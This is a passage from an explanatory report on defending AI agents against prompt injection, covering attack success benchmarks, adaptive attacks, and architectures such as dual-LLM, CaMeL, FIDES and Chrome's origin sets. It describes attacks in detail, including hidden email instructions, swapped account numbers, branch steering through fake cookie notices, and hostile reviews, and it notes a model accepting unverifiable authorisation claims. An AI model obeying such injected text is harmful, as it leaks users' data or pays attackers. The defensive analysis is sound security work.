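| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer, with safeguards | – | 57.1% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's indirect injection benchmark | – | 5.5% after 15 |
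| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's indirect injection benchmark | – | 2.0% after 15 |

The table does not show a single steady decline because the tests differ. The last two rows use the same test, and the success rate fell by almost two thirds from one model to the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports a further improvement and calls Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model so far on the external benchmark.

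The same card also reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation that it cannot verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. This result comes from a general audit of the model's behaviour, not from the injection tests, but the refund email made a similar claim when it said that a department head had given approval. A model can therefore become better at ignoring hidden commands while becoming more willing to believe false statements.

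OpenAI reported results for GPT-6 Sol on 7 October 2026. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), the model scored 99.99% for robustness against direct attacks, which someone types into the chat, and 97.13% against indirect ones. The indirect score is the relevant one for an agent that reads other people's pages. If the scores are the share of attacks that failed, about one direct attack in 10,000 succeeded and about one indirect attack in 35.

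These scores are not a sound basis for ranking GPT-6 Sol against Opus 5, because each score depends on which attacks the testers chose and how many attempts they allowed. The companies also present their results differently. Anthropic reports coding, computer use and browser use separately, while OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers prompt injection in a single section.

Some evidence on Google's latest models comes from PromptArmor, a company that sells AI security. Its *FrontierBreach* benchmark tests models on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, while an attacker tries to steal data, install ransomware or tamper with systems. PromptArmor reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, and says its benchmark is the only known one with any success against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. That claim promotes the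 benchmark, but it also suggests that the model is hard to attack. Less than a year earlier, attacks on Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 succeeded up to 92% of the time.

### What a zero means

No successes in 129 scenarios is a very good result, but the true success rate could still be above zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of the attacks that Opus 5 will meet, the rate could be as high as 2.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, the chance of 129 failures in a row would be about 5% ((1 − 0.023)^129 ≈ 0.05).

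Real attackers, though, look for whatever the tests missed rather than sending random samples. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, examined this problem in *The Attacker Moves Second*, using 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get round a model's rules). Some defences relied on training, while others used special prompts or filters. In the original tests of most of these defences, the reported success rate for attackers was near zero.

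The researchers then attacked each defence with methods adapted to it, and the attacks' success rate rose above 90% for most of the 12. Human participants in a prize competition did better than the automated attacks. The original tests had mostly measured how well each defence stopped attacks that predated it.

SOPBench and the fuzzing study found the same pattern on a smaller scale. Leaks to Reddit more than doubled once the attacks could improve, and products that had blocked every simple attack failed most of the time ten rounds later. A near-zero attack success rate against a fixed list of attacks is therefore weak evidence of security.

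The 2026 results will not necessarily collapse in the same way. Many of the 12 defences were academic projects applied to smaller models, and large companies have since had a year to respond. Some of their tests, including Anthropic's tests of Claude for Chrome, already use attackers that adapt. Opus 5's rate on Gray Swan's benchmark also allows for 15 attempts.

The company that trains a model usually also designs or commissions the tests, and an attacker with a valuable target may keep trying for longer than those tests run. *The Attacker Moves Second* gives a strong reason to ask how hard testers tried to raise any low attack success rate they report, though it gives no reason to think that adaptive attacks will always succeed.

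### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Even a small success rate adds up when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* = 1%, the attacker has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts, and about a 63% chance in 100.

For GPT-6 Sol's indirect score, the formula gives an attacker a 50% chance of success within about 24 attempts and a 95% chance within 100. It assumes that each new attempt succeeds at the average rate for a set of different attacks, but the results for Opus 4.5 contradict this. Attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, so the formula predicts a success rate of 38% within ten attempts and 99% within 100. The Decoder reports measured rates of 33.6% and 63%. For Opus 4.6 operating a computer without safeguards,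 the formula predicts near-certain success by the 200th attempt, but the measured rate was 78.6%.

Repetition helped the attackers less than the formula predicts because the attempts were not independent. Some targets are harder than others, and an attacker who has failed 50 times against one target is probably facing a hard one. Suppose only 63% of Gray Swan's cases had a weakness its attacks could exploit. Each attempt would have to succeed 7.5% of the time in those cases to produce the overall average of 4.7%. Ten attempts would then break 34% of all cases and 100 attempts would break 63%, almost exactly as measured. A gradual range from easy to hard could produce similar figures, so the match does not establish that the cases fall into two groups.

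If something like this is true, an average rate is a poor guide to any particular user's risk. Users whose tasks are among the hard cases are safe from this set of attacks, however often the attacker repeats them. For other users, the attacker has an even chance of succeeding within about nine attempts. Users cannot tell which group their task belongs to.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, so it can also underestimate the success of an attacker who learns from failures. The products in the fuzzing study stopped all the simple attacks, so a calculation based on that rate would have predicted no successes after any number of rounds. But Cohen measured a success rate of at least 58% by the tenth round, because the fuzzer learned from each failure.

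The number of attempts an attacker gets depends on the product. A person who receives 100 strange emails from one sender may notice, and the mail provider may block them. On a web page, an attacker can try the text on each new visitor without arousing suspicion. An agent that runs in the background and retries failed tasks may open the same hostile page several times for one user. A vendor that spots an attack can end the attempts by blocking it for everyone.

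When one attack reaches many people, their outcomes are linked because their agents are copies of the same model. Suppose 10,000 people's agents read a hostile page, and each agent has a 1% chance of following its instructions. If the outcomes are independent, about 100 people will be victims. If they are perfectly linked, there is a 99% chance of no victims and a 1% chance of 10,000. The average is 100 in both cases, but a bank or insurer would much rather plan for a steady 100 than for a rare day when every customer loses money.

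An attacker can test texts on their own account and publish only one that works, so the failed attempts happen before any real visitor sees the page. The 1% average from the developer's tests therefore doesn't describe the attack that a visitor's agent reads.

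## Designs that separate the model that reads from the model that acts

Even well-trained models may follow some hidden instructions, and since 2023 researchers have proposed designs that assume such failures will happen. In these designs, one model reads, another acts, and ordinary software controls what passes between them.

Suppose a user tells an assistant to "find the invoice in my email and pay it". The inbox holds an invoice from the user's plumber, but an attacker can also email the user. In a forwarding attack, the attacker hides text in an email instructing the assistant to send the user's bank statements to a stranger, which the user never requested. In an account-number attack, the attacker sends an email that looks like the plumber's invoice but lists the attacker's bank account. The assistant then makes the payment the user wanted, but to the wrong person. Both attacks can work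 on an ordinary agent, where the same model reads the inbox and calls the payment tool.

### The dual-LLM pattern

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting the work between two large language models (LLMs). The privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted content and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, runs the tools and stores the data. The privileged model refers to stored data by named placeholders and never sees the data itself.

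Willison's own example is a request to summarise an email. The invoice request would run like this:

1. The controller passes the user's request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model asks for emails about invoices. The controller fetches them and stores them as `EMAILS`.
3. The privileged model asks for the account number and amount of the invoice in `EMAILS`.
4. The quarantined model reads the emails and returns both values. The controller stores them as `ACCOUNT` and `AMOUNT`, and tells the privileged model only that they exist.
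5. The privileged model calls the payment tool with `ACCOUNT` and `AMOUNT`.
6. The controller fills in the real values and makes the payment.

The forwarding attack fails at the fourth step. Hidden text can make the quarantined model return anything, but that model cannot send email, and the privileged model, which can, never reads the text. Willison allows one exception to the rule against showing the quarantined model's output to the privileged model. If the quarantined model only has to sort an email into one of a few fixed categories, the controller can check that the answer is one of them and then pass it to the privileged model.

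The protection fails if the controller leaks untrusted text to the privileged model, and Willison worried that programmers would make this mistake as they added features. It also requires the user's own request to be safe, which it is not if the user has pasted in a stranger's text. A hijacked quarantined model can still write a summary that tricks the reader into, for instance, copying private data to another website. Willison himself called the solution "pretty bad" because it makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use. It has still been influential, and Google's Chrome team drew partly on it for a second model that checks an agent's proposed actions.

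### A placeholder that holds the attacker's account number

The dual-LLM pattern does not stop the account-number attack, because the design permits every step of it. The quarantined model returns the attacker's account number, the controller stores it as `ACCOUNT`, and the privileged model pays that account as planned.

Researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out this gap in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in a file of meeting notes. Anyone who can get text into the notes can have the document sent to an address of their own. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) describes this as a flaw he had not known about.

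A program's control flow is which operations run and in what order, and its data flow is the values that go into them. Willison's pattern protects the control flow but not the data flow. An attacker can therefore supply false values without a hidden instruction, using a forged invoice or an email like the one that falsely claimed approval for a travel refund.

### CaMeL turns the request into a program

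DeepMind's own system, CaMeL (short for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning"), adds a check on the data. The privileged model writes its whole plan as a program, in a restricted form of the Python language, before the system reads any untrusted content. For the invoice, the program might be:

```
emails  = search_email("invoice")
invoice = ask_quarantined_model("Extract the account and amount", emails)
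pay(account=invoice.account, amount=invoice.amount)
```

A custom interpreter runs the program one operation at a time. It tags every value with where the value came from and who may read it. The emails come from outsiders, so the interpreter tags `emails` as untrusted. It copies that tag to `invoice`, which the program derived from `emails`, and then to the account number. DeepMind calls these tags capabilities, a term related to the permissions that Hardy recommended for the compiler at Tymshare.

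Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a policy. A developer might always allow email searches but allow payments only to accounts from a trusted source, such as the user's saved payees. If the account number came from an email, the interpreter stops and prompts the user.

In the account-number attack, the system now asks the user before paying. It also asks before paying the plumber's real invoice, because that account number came from an email too. The tags record that the number arrived by email, but not whether the plumber wrote it. If the user has paid the plumber before, the policy can compare the number with the saved one and allow the payment without asking if they match.

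CaMeL guarantees that text the system reads while running cannot add a tool call to the program, and that no tool runs with values its policy forbids. The guarantee assumes that the user, the privileged model and the tools are trustworthy, and that someone has written correct policies and keeps them up to date. DeepMind's researchers say they have not fully solved prompt injection, partly because users who see too many questions will approve everything. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he still has trouble thinking through such policies.

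*The Same Zero* (2026) describes a policy failure that did not show up in the test results. One defence checked the recipient of a message by looking for fields with names such as "recipient", "to" or "email". The email tool in the test used "recipients", "cc" and "bcc", so the check never ran on an email and raised no false alarms that could have revealed the problem.

### How many tasks CaMeL completes

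Researchers who build these systems mostly test them on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging service Slack. In one task, which *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reproduces, the agent must pay a bill stored in a text file.

CaMeL stops the benchmark's attacks but completes far fewer tasks than an unprotected agent in independent tests. In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) ran it with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it completed 30.9% of tasks, compared with 61.9% for the same model without a defence. They gave the planner three attempts instead of the usual ten to save computing costs, and put the original result at about 35%. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version of CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 tasks and let through none of 629 attacks. These figures depend heavily on the model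 that writes the program, so a stronger model could complete more tasks.

Some of the loss comes from the policies. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed 7 of the 21 Slack tasks with its policies switched on. A similar system, TypeGuard, fell from 15 to 8 when its developers enabled the policies. They observed that many of the tasks require data to move in ways no secure policy would permit, so the benchmark counts some correct refusals as failures.

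Writing the plan first causes other failures. If the user says "do what John asks in his email", the privileged model cannot write the program, because the necessary steps are in a text it is not allowed to read. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks often require an agent to change its plan partway through, and CaMeL completed none of the tasks.

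### FIDES and its labels

Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), gives the privileged model more freedom. The model chooses one step at a time and can also read the contents of a placeholder, but the labels on that data then restrict what it can do next.

Each label records the data's integrity and confidentiality. Integrity is T for trusted data or U for untrusted data, and anything made from both is U. Confidentiality is the set of people who may read the data. If the system combines two items, only people who could read both may read the result.

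Suppose the assistant compares the invoice with the user's bank balance to see whether there is enough money. The email has the label (U, {user, plumber}), because its sender and its recipient may both read it. The balance has the label (T, {user, bank}). FIDES combines them with an operation called a join, written ⊔:

- Integrity: U ⊔ T = U
- Readers: {user, plumber} ∩ {user, bank} = {user}

The comparison therefore has the label (U, {user}). A confidentiality policy allows data to be sent only to its listed readers, so the assistant may not send the comparison to the plumber. An integrity policy allows consequential actions, such as payments, only when they are based on trusted data. If the comparison entered the planner's context, the whole context would become untrusted and FIDES would block any later payment.

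To keep the planner's context trusted, FIDES puts any result that would lower the context's label into a placeholder. The planner can then search the inbox, have a quarantined model extract an account number, and call the payment tool with a placeholder for that number. The user made the decision to pay, but the placeholder is labelled U (untrusted) because the account number came from an email.

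If the FIDES policy checks only the decision to pay, the payment goes through and the attacker gets the money. If the policy also requires a trusted account number, FIDES blocks the attack, but it also blocks every genuine invoice from a new supplier. The policies that Costa and colleagues used on AgentDojo did not check the values passed to tools, so their results are weak evidence about attacks that swap account numbers.

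When the planner needs information from the email, FIDES also lets it restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, or to a short list. The label records how much information that answer can carry. A yes or no carries one bit, and a choice among eight saved payees carries at most three, since 2³ = 8. A policy may accept such an answer even though it comes from untrusted text. The attacker could then cause a payment to the wrong saved payee, but could not add a new payee to the list.

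### What FIDES guarantees

For confidentiality, Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, which means that the steps the system follows do not copy secret data into anything an outsider can observe. The property does not cover what an outsider can work out from which steps the system takes. If the assistant pays the plumber only when the balance is above £1,000, a prompt payment reveals something about the balance. A stricter property would prevent this leak, but the assistant could then take hardly any visible action after reading anything secret. The proof also does not cover clues such as timing.

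FIDES's guarantees assume that the user's request, the model's settings and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, and that the labels are correct. In the tests, Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if at least one attack in AgentDojo used it. A company deploying FIDES has no such list of attacks, so it would have to decide for itself whether strangers can write to a calendar title or a payment reference. If it wrongly labelled a field as trusted, attackers could use that field to get past the protection.

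The benchmark's attacks succeeded 152 times against a simple agent and 21 times against FIDES when the policies were off, and never succeeded against either when they were on. The placeholders therefore matter less for security than for usefulness, because they let the agent keep working under policies that would otherwise stop it. The table gives the percentage of tasks that GPT-4o completed when there was no attack.

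| AgentDojo setting | No defence | Simple agent with labels and policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Average task completion across the four settings falls from 84% without a defence to 50% with FIDES. Many of the banking tasks fail by design, because the user asks the agent to read a file and carry out the instructions in it, which the policy exists to prevent. The travel failures were mostly due to GPT-4o's poor handling of placeholders. Switching to OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, raised travel completion from 41% to 68%.

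Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that such comparisons are unfair to FIDES because the undefended agent may do anything without asking, while real products usually ask for approval before a consequential action. They therefore counted the tasks each agent finished without any approval when it had to ask before any action that no policy had cleared. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the ordinary agent finished 24.3% of tasks this way, FIDES 50.1%, and Prudentia, their improved version of FIDES, 59.1%. On this measure, the labels save work only for users who would otherwise have had to approve the actions.

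Prudentia gives the planner the policies so that it can look for a plan they allow. Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data. If an email lists ten things to do, the user endorses the email once instead of approving ten actions. For the invoice, one endorsement would let the planner read the email and pay. However, endorsement makes the entire email trusted, including any text the user cannot see. Protection against the account-number attack would depend on a safe approval screen, whose design Kolluri and colleagues leave to future work.

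### Deciding where an account number may come from

CaMeL and FIDES can trace the account number to an email, but the user needs to know whether the plumber sent it. Two newer systems use evidence that an attacker cannot forge just by writing text.

Ma and colleagues built ROPE, which reads the user's request before the agent starts and sets a rule for every sensitive value, such as a payee. Depending on the task, the rule may accept a value from the request, from a sender whom the user named and whose identity the email system has verified, or from the user's records, such as past payments. When the agent tries to pay, ordinary software looks for the exact account number in the accepted sources.

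Which accounts ROPE accepts depends on how the user words the request. "Find the invoice in my email and pay it" names no sender, so ROPE could accept an account the user has paid before but not a new one. "Pay the invoice from Dana's Plumbing" would let it accept a new account number sent from Dana's verified email address. If the number appears only in an unsigned attachment, ROPE refuses it even when the user has named the file, because anyone could have written the file.

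Ma and colleagues prove that a value found only in text an attacker can write cannot reach a parameter guarded this way. They assume that the email system identifies senders correctly, that the records are sound and that the list of sensitive parameters is complete. An attacker who has broken into the plumber's mailbox would pass the check. Hidden text can still steer the agent towards the wrong one of several accepted accounts. On tasks that change as they go, ROPE reduces the agent's usefulness less than CaMeL does. With GPT-4o-mini, the agent completed 36.7% of the AgentDyn tasks with ROPE and 46.7% without any defence.

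*SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) accepts a destination only if the user named it or a tool returned it in a dedicated field, such as an email's sender or a transaction's account. Injected instructions usually arrive in free text instead, so the design doesn't use a model to set rules for each task. If an account number appears only in the body of an invoice, the software refuses the payment.

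Because this would block many legitimate requests, a second model may reconsider some refusals. In one test, the request was to "pay the bill", and the second model approved a transfer to the attacker's account. A filter that removes text resembling instructions prevented the transfer, because SPILLWAY never lets the second model approve a destination found in the removed text. The filter uses fixed rules, so it protects only against attacks that those rules detect.

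### Six patterns and what each forbids

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) places the dual-LLM pattern and CaMeL in a larger family of designs. The paper starts from the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. The patterns achieve this to different degrees by forbidding some of what a general-purpose agent is allowed to do.

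| Pattern | What it forbids | Effect on the invoice request |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model may not see the results of the actions it chooses | It can pick "pay a saved bill" from a menu but cannot read an invoice |
| Plan, then execute | Tool results may not change the planned actions | It blocks forwarding, but the account number can be the attacker's |
| Map-reduce | A model that reads one document may not use tools or affect how the system handles other documents | A hostile email can pass itself off as an invoice but cannot alter the plumber's |
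| Dual LLM | The acting model may not read untrusted text, and the reading model may not act | It blocks forwarding, but a placeholder can hold the attacker's account number |
| Code, then execute | Untrusted text may not change the program | The same gap remains unless policies check the values, as in CaMeL |
| Context minimisation | The user's request may not stay in the context after the model has turned it into a query | It helps little, because the hostile text is in the email and not in the request |

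Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate the map-reduce pattern with an agent that collects the month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. A separate model examines each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can get a hostile file included, but could also get a file included by sending a real invoice.

The patterns do not fully protect an email assistant. If the user asks for a reply to an email from the attacker, a quarantined model drafts the reply, and the privileged model sends it without reading it. Hidden instructions in the email can make the quarantined model include confidential details in the draft, if it has access to them. The action and the recipient both look correct because the user asked for a reply to this person.

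Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can offer reliable security guarantees, and they recommend building agents for narrower purposes. An agent that only pays known suppliers can be held to rules that would be too strict for a personal assistant. Companies that sell one assistant for everything give up the option of using such strict rules.

### The OpenClaw experiment

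Trend Micro researchers Cheng and Tsao measured how much of the benefit comes from separating the models and how much from restricting the format of messages in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (March 2026). They ran their experiment on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, using attacks from an earlier Microsoft competition in which participants tried to make an email assistant send unauthorised messages.

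Cheng and Tsao tested two measures, each alone and then both together, on the same 649 attacks. The first separated reading from acting: a reader agent saw the emails but could only store a summary, and an actor agent could send email but saw only that summary. The second required the agent to write its summary in fixed fields, such as sender, subject and action items.

| Configuration | Successful attacks out of 649 | Rate |
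|---|---|---|
| One agent, no defence | 649 | 100% |
| One agent, structured messages | 92 | 14.18% |
| Two agents, free-form messages | 2 | 0.31% |
| Two agents, structured messages | 0 | 0% |

Separating the agents provided most of the protection. A single agent that uses structured messages still reads the attack and has the sending tool, so a persuasive email can get it to send something without going through the summary. In the separated version, the agent that reads the email has no sending tool, so the email can't make it send anything directly.

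The first row shows 100% because Cheng and Tsao kept only attacks that had already succeeded. They ran 22,899 different attacks against a single agent using GPT-5 mini, and 649 (2.83%) worked. A model's behaviour varies from run to run, so some of the 649 would probably have failed on a second attempt even without a defence. The participants had written the attacks to beat a single assistant, so none was designed to survive a summary and then persuade a second agent.

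As with Opus 5's zero in 129 browser scenarios, the true rate here could be above zero, up to about 0.46% for attacks like these. Cheng and Tsao found injected content in 63.7% of the reader's summaries in the full version. The actor did not act on that content, but it did read the summaries, whereas Willison's privileged model sees only placeholders.

The experiment also does not test the account-number attack. The user wanted a summary, so any email the agent sent was plainly unauthorised. If the task had been to pay an invoice, the reader could have put the attacker's account number in the correct field, and the actor would have had no basis for rejecting it.

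### Twin Agent and the length of a hint

Placeholders let almost nothing reach the acting model, while OpenClaw's summaries let through a lot. In July 2026, Hu and colleagues described a system that lets developers adjust how much gets through. It pairs an Explore Agent, which reads untrusted content but cannot take privileged actions, with a Safe Agent, which can act but does not read that content. The Explore Agent follows the Safe Agent's progress and sends it short hints about what to do next. The software truncates or blocks any hint above a set length, and a detector checks the rest for injections.

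They tested it on software repairs, where an agent has to fix a bug described by a member of the public. When no information could cross from the reader to the actor, the agent fixed nothing, because the model that could edit the code had no information about the bug. With hints of up to 100 characters, GPT-5.2 fixed 62.5% of the bugs, slightly more than the 61.2% it fixed without a defence. The planted attacks succeeded 97% of the time against the undefended agent and never against the pair. On AgentDojo, with hints of up to 200 characters, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 62.9% of tasks with the design and 61.9% without it.

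The limit works because attacks on the strongest current models tend to need a lot of text. Hu and colleagues also tested limits from 50 to 200 characters. Longer hints helped the Safe Agent complete more tasks but also let more attacks succeed.

The researchers then wrote attacks specifically for this design. They optimised short messages to persuade the Safe Agent and planted an instruction telling the Explore Agent to pass them on, which it did every time. Suspicious hints got past the detector in 57 of 232 cases, and in 11 of those (4.7% of the total) the Safe Agent eventually carried out the attack. None of the 11 attacks succeeded again when the researchers reran each one five times, so they attributed the original successes to chance. An attacker who can keep trying could still succeed this way.

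Hu and colleagues offer no formal guarantee. Twin Agent depends on the Safe Agent resisting a short injection, so part of its security still comes from training. The length limit targets persuasive text and does little to stop false values. An international bank account number has at most 34 characters, so a hint could contain the attacker's account number and the amount due without anything that resembles an instruction.

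### Extending CaMeL to agents that use a screen

These systems mostly call tools with clear names and fields. An agent that uses a bank's website must instead find the right button on the screen and click it, which seems to require looking at the page before each step. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) still had the privileged model write its whole program before any model had looked at the screen.

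The program has branches for the different things the screen might show. To pay the invoice, it might use a quarantined vision model to check whether the bank's login page is open, and choose a branch based on the result. It then uses the model to locate the payment button and clicks there. On average, these programs contained 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for CaMeL on AgentDojo. Roughly half of each program dealt with situations that did not arise.

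The researchers tested this design on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop applications. Claude Sonnet 4.5 retained up to 57% of the performance it had without a defence when a task counted as complete if any of five separate programs succeeded, and 28% with one program. The lower figure is closer to ordinary use, because someone who wants an invoice paid once cannot run five programs and keep the best outcome. Performance depended more on the model that wrote the program than on the one that looked at the screen, which suggests that better planners will narrow the gap.

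Hidden text on a page cannot add a step to the program, but it can influence which branch the program takes, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In one demonstration, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The program included a step for closing cookie notices, so the vision model returned the advertisement's position, and the click took the agent to the attacker's site. A second attack slightly changed an advertisement's pixels. The researchers tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code and asking another model for a second opinion, but both attacks could still succeed. Steering a bank transfer would be harder, because the attacker would have to deceive the vision model several times in a coordinated way.

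CaMeL's policies are little help when an agent acts by clicking, and Foerster and colleagues left them out. A policy can check the account field of a payment tool, but a click specifies only a position on the screen. The same click might pay a plumber, pay an attacker or close a window. Software must determine what the button does before it can apply a rule about payees.

A structured description of the page supplies some of that meaning. Kolluri and colleagues gave Prudentia a text outline of each web page in which buttons and input boxes were trusted and anything written by the site's users was hidden in placeholders. In 84 test cases on imitation Reddit and GitLab sites, no attacks succeeded and the agent never had to ask for approval. However, the users' tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, which the planner can do without reading what other people have written. Paying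 an invoice requires information from the email, so the agent would again need a trusted source for the account number.

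## Separations built into browsers

A browser often cannot determine what a click will do, but it can identify which website will receive the click and which cookies will be sent with it. Browser makers and researchers have therefore designed separations around websites, accounts and sessions, which software can enforce without interpreting the page's content.

### A separate profile for the agent

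Brave runs its agent, called AI browsing, in a separate browser profile that shares no cookies, logins or other site data with the user's everyday profile. An agent hijacked by a hostile page therefore cannot use the bank account or inbox that the user has open in another window. In the Reddit attack on Comet, the assistant read a one-time password in the user's Gmail, but an agent in a fresh profile would have reached only Gmail's login page.

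Brave's ordinary assistant, Leo, can suggest AI browsing but cannot start it without the user's consent, so a hostile page that Leo is summarising cannot activate the agent by itself. The agent works in a visible tab, and Brave bars it from the browser's settings, unencrypted pages and sites that the Safe Browsing service has flagged as dangerous. Since May 2026, users of any version of the browser have been able to try the feature by turning on an experimental setting.

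The separation weakens with use because, according to Brave's help page, the profile and its data remain after the user closes the window. Someone who logs in to a shop there one week and to their email the next gives the agent access to both sessions, much as they would in an ordinary browser. To prevent this, they would have to clear the profile between tasks and log in again each time. Many of the uses Brave suggests, such as comparing prices or checking facts, need no account, but the agent can't pay a bill or answer an email from a fresh profile until the user logs in.

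Trail of Bits recommends similar isolation for an agent's tools. It calls this effective but restrictive, because much of the appeal of agentic browsers comes from their access to existing logins.

Atlas let users choose a logged-out mode for each task. OpenAI said the agent could then start work without being logged in to any site. Futurism quotes a help page stating that the agent also had no access to the computer's files, other apps, saved passwords or autofill data.

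Logged-out mode protected the user's accounts but not private information in the request itself. It also depended on the user knowing in advance whether a task would need an account. Willison quoted OpenAI's security chief advising users to keep logged-in mode for "well-scoped actions on very trusted sites", and worried that the company's talk of "defense in depth" would give people a false sense of security.

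### A second model that does not read the page

Brave and Chrome both use a second model to check what the agent is about to do. Brave's "alignment checker" receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the first model's response, and judges whether the response matches what the user wanted. If it finds a mismatch, Brave warns the user and asks for permission. The checker never receives the page's raw text, so an instruction hidden in the page cannot reach it directly.

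The instruction can still reach the checker indirectly. Brave concedes that a page can influence the first model's output in a way meant to mislead the checker. For example, if the output includes a reason for an action, the attacker may have shaped that reason.

Parker writes that Chrome's User Alignment Critic receives only metadata about a proposed action and either approves or rejects the action. This gives an attacker less opportunity to influence the critic, though Parker does not list what the metadata contains. If it includes text that the agent intends to type, some of that text may come from the page.

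Chrome lets the model that plans the actions read the page, unlike the dual-LLM pattern and CaMeL, which partly inspired Chrome's critic. Text on the page could therefore hijack the planner, and the critic can only veto the actions that the planner proposes.

A veto works well against an action unrelated to the request, such as opening the inbox while shopping for a T-shirt. It is much weaker against the account-number attack, because a payment that appears to go to the plumber matches the request and the critic has no evidence about whose account it is.

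The critic can also reject legitimate steps because it lacks the page context needed to understand them. When it rejects a step, Chrome sends the planner feedback so that it can try another plan, and can return control to the user after repeated failures. The feedback helps the planner recover from mistakes, but if the planner has been hijacked, it also gives the attacker another attempt. Parker gives no figures for how many attacks the critic stops.

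### Readable and writable sites in Chrome

Chrome's other separation, Agent Origin Sets, limits which websites the agent can use for a task. Each session has two lists of sites. The agent can read sites on the read-only list, and can read, click and type on sites on the read-writable list. A gating function decides which sites are relevant to the task. Like the critic, it receives no web content.

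Google's example is an agent that collects ingredients on one site and fills a shopping cart on another. The recipe site goes on the read-only list and the shop on the read-writable list. If the recipe page contains an advertisement in a frame from an unrelated site, Chrome leaves the frame out of what it sends to the model.

Now suppose someone has left a comment under the recipe instructing AI agents to copy the user's latest emails into the comment box. The inbox is on neither list, so the agent cannot open it unless the gating function classifies it as relevant to the task. The recipe site is read-only, so the agent also cannot type anything into the comment box, including information from the shop such as the user's delivery address.

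The lists can grow during a task. If the planner tries to open a new site, or a page redirects to one, a version of the critic checks whether the site is relevant. Chrome also uses fixed rules to restrict web addresses written by the model to known, public ones, since an address can carry stolen data. These rules block the route used in several of the earlier attacks, but could also stop the agent from composing a legitimate address that is unique to one user.

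Parker wrote in December 2025 that the first version of Chrome's agent tracked only the read-writable list, because Google wanted to see how real tasks worked with the restrictions before adding more. That list can limit where the agent acts without limiting what it reads, which fits the University of Washington audit a few weeks later, in which Chrome's agent read frames from other sites. If Chrome puts the recipe site on that list so that the agent can open it, the agent can type there too, and the hostile comment could get it to enter data from the shop.

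It is unclear whether Google has since added the read-only list. In *Future Mode Part 2*, Google's August post for business customers, Berschadski (2026) wrote that the company was "extending" site isolation by limiting agents to sites relevant to the task. He described the critic and the pauses for human approval, but did not distinguish readable sites from writable ones.

Berschadski also promised that an agent would have no more access to company data than the employee using it. This stops employees from using the agent to get around company rules, but a hijacked agent could still reach everything the employee can. One of his examples is an agent that reads profiles on professional networking sites and creates candidate files in a company's recruitment system. Candidates write their own profiles, and those who already hide white text in their CVs could try the same trick on this agent.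 Because both sites are relevant to the task, the origin sets would let the agent read the hidden text and act in the recruitment system.

### A hostile review on the shop

The attack in the lasagne example is harder to stop if the attacker writes on the shop's own site. The agent reads customer reviews to choose between two brands of pasta, and one review contains hidden instructions. Chrome cannot make the shop read-only, because the agent has to fill the cart there, and it cannot hide the shop from the model either.

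The attacker might want the agent to choose a more expensive brand, change the delivery address or post the customer's home address in a public review. Each of these actions happens entirely on the shop's site, so the origin sets permit them all. OpenAI's security chief gave the example of adding ingredients to a cart when he explained the logged-in mode in Atlas. However, a user who trusts a shop may have no reason to trust the strangers who review its products.

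Chrome has to rely on its other protections against this attack. The critic would probably reject posting a review, because that isn't part of filling a cart, but it might allow a more expensive pasta, which still fits the request. A classifier also scans each page for injections and can block actions based on what it finds, though Google accepts that it will miss some injections.

The user's approval is the last check. Chrome asks before the agent visits banking or medical sites on a fixed list, and before it signs in with a password saved in Google Password Manager. Chrome has to recognise purchases, messages and other consequential actions before it can ask about them, so Parker writes only that the agent "will try to pause". A customer who approves an order can catch a wrong delivery address if the screen shows it, but may not remember which brand of pasta was cheaper.

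A browser cannot use origins to separate a shop's own text from its customers' text, since both come from the same host. Prudentia, the system that hid users' posts in placeholders on imitation Reddit pages, separates text within a page. To do that on the open web, the browser would need to know who wrote each part of every page.

### Trail of Bits' rule for mixed contexts

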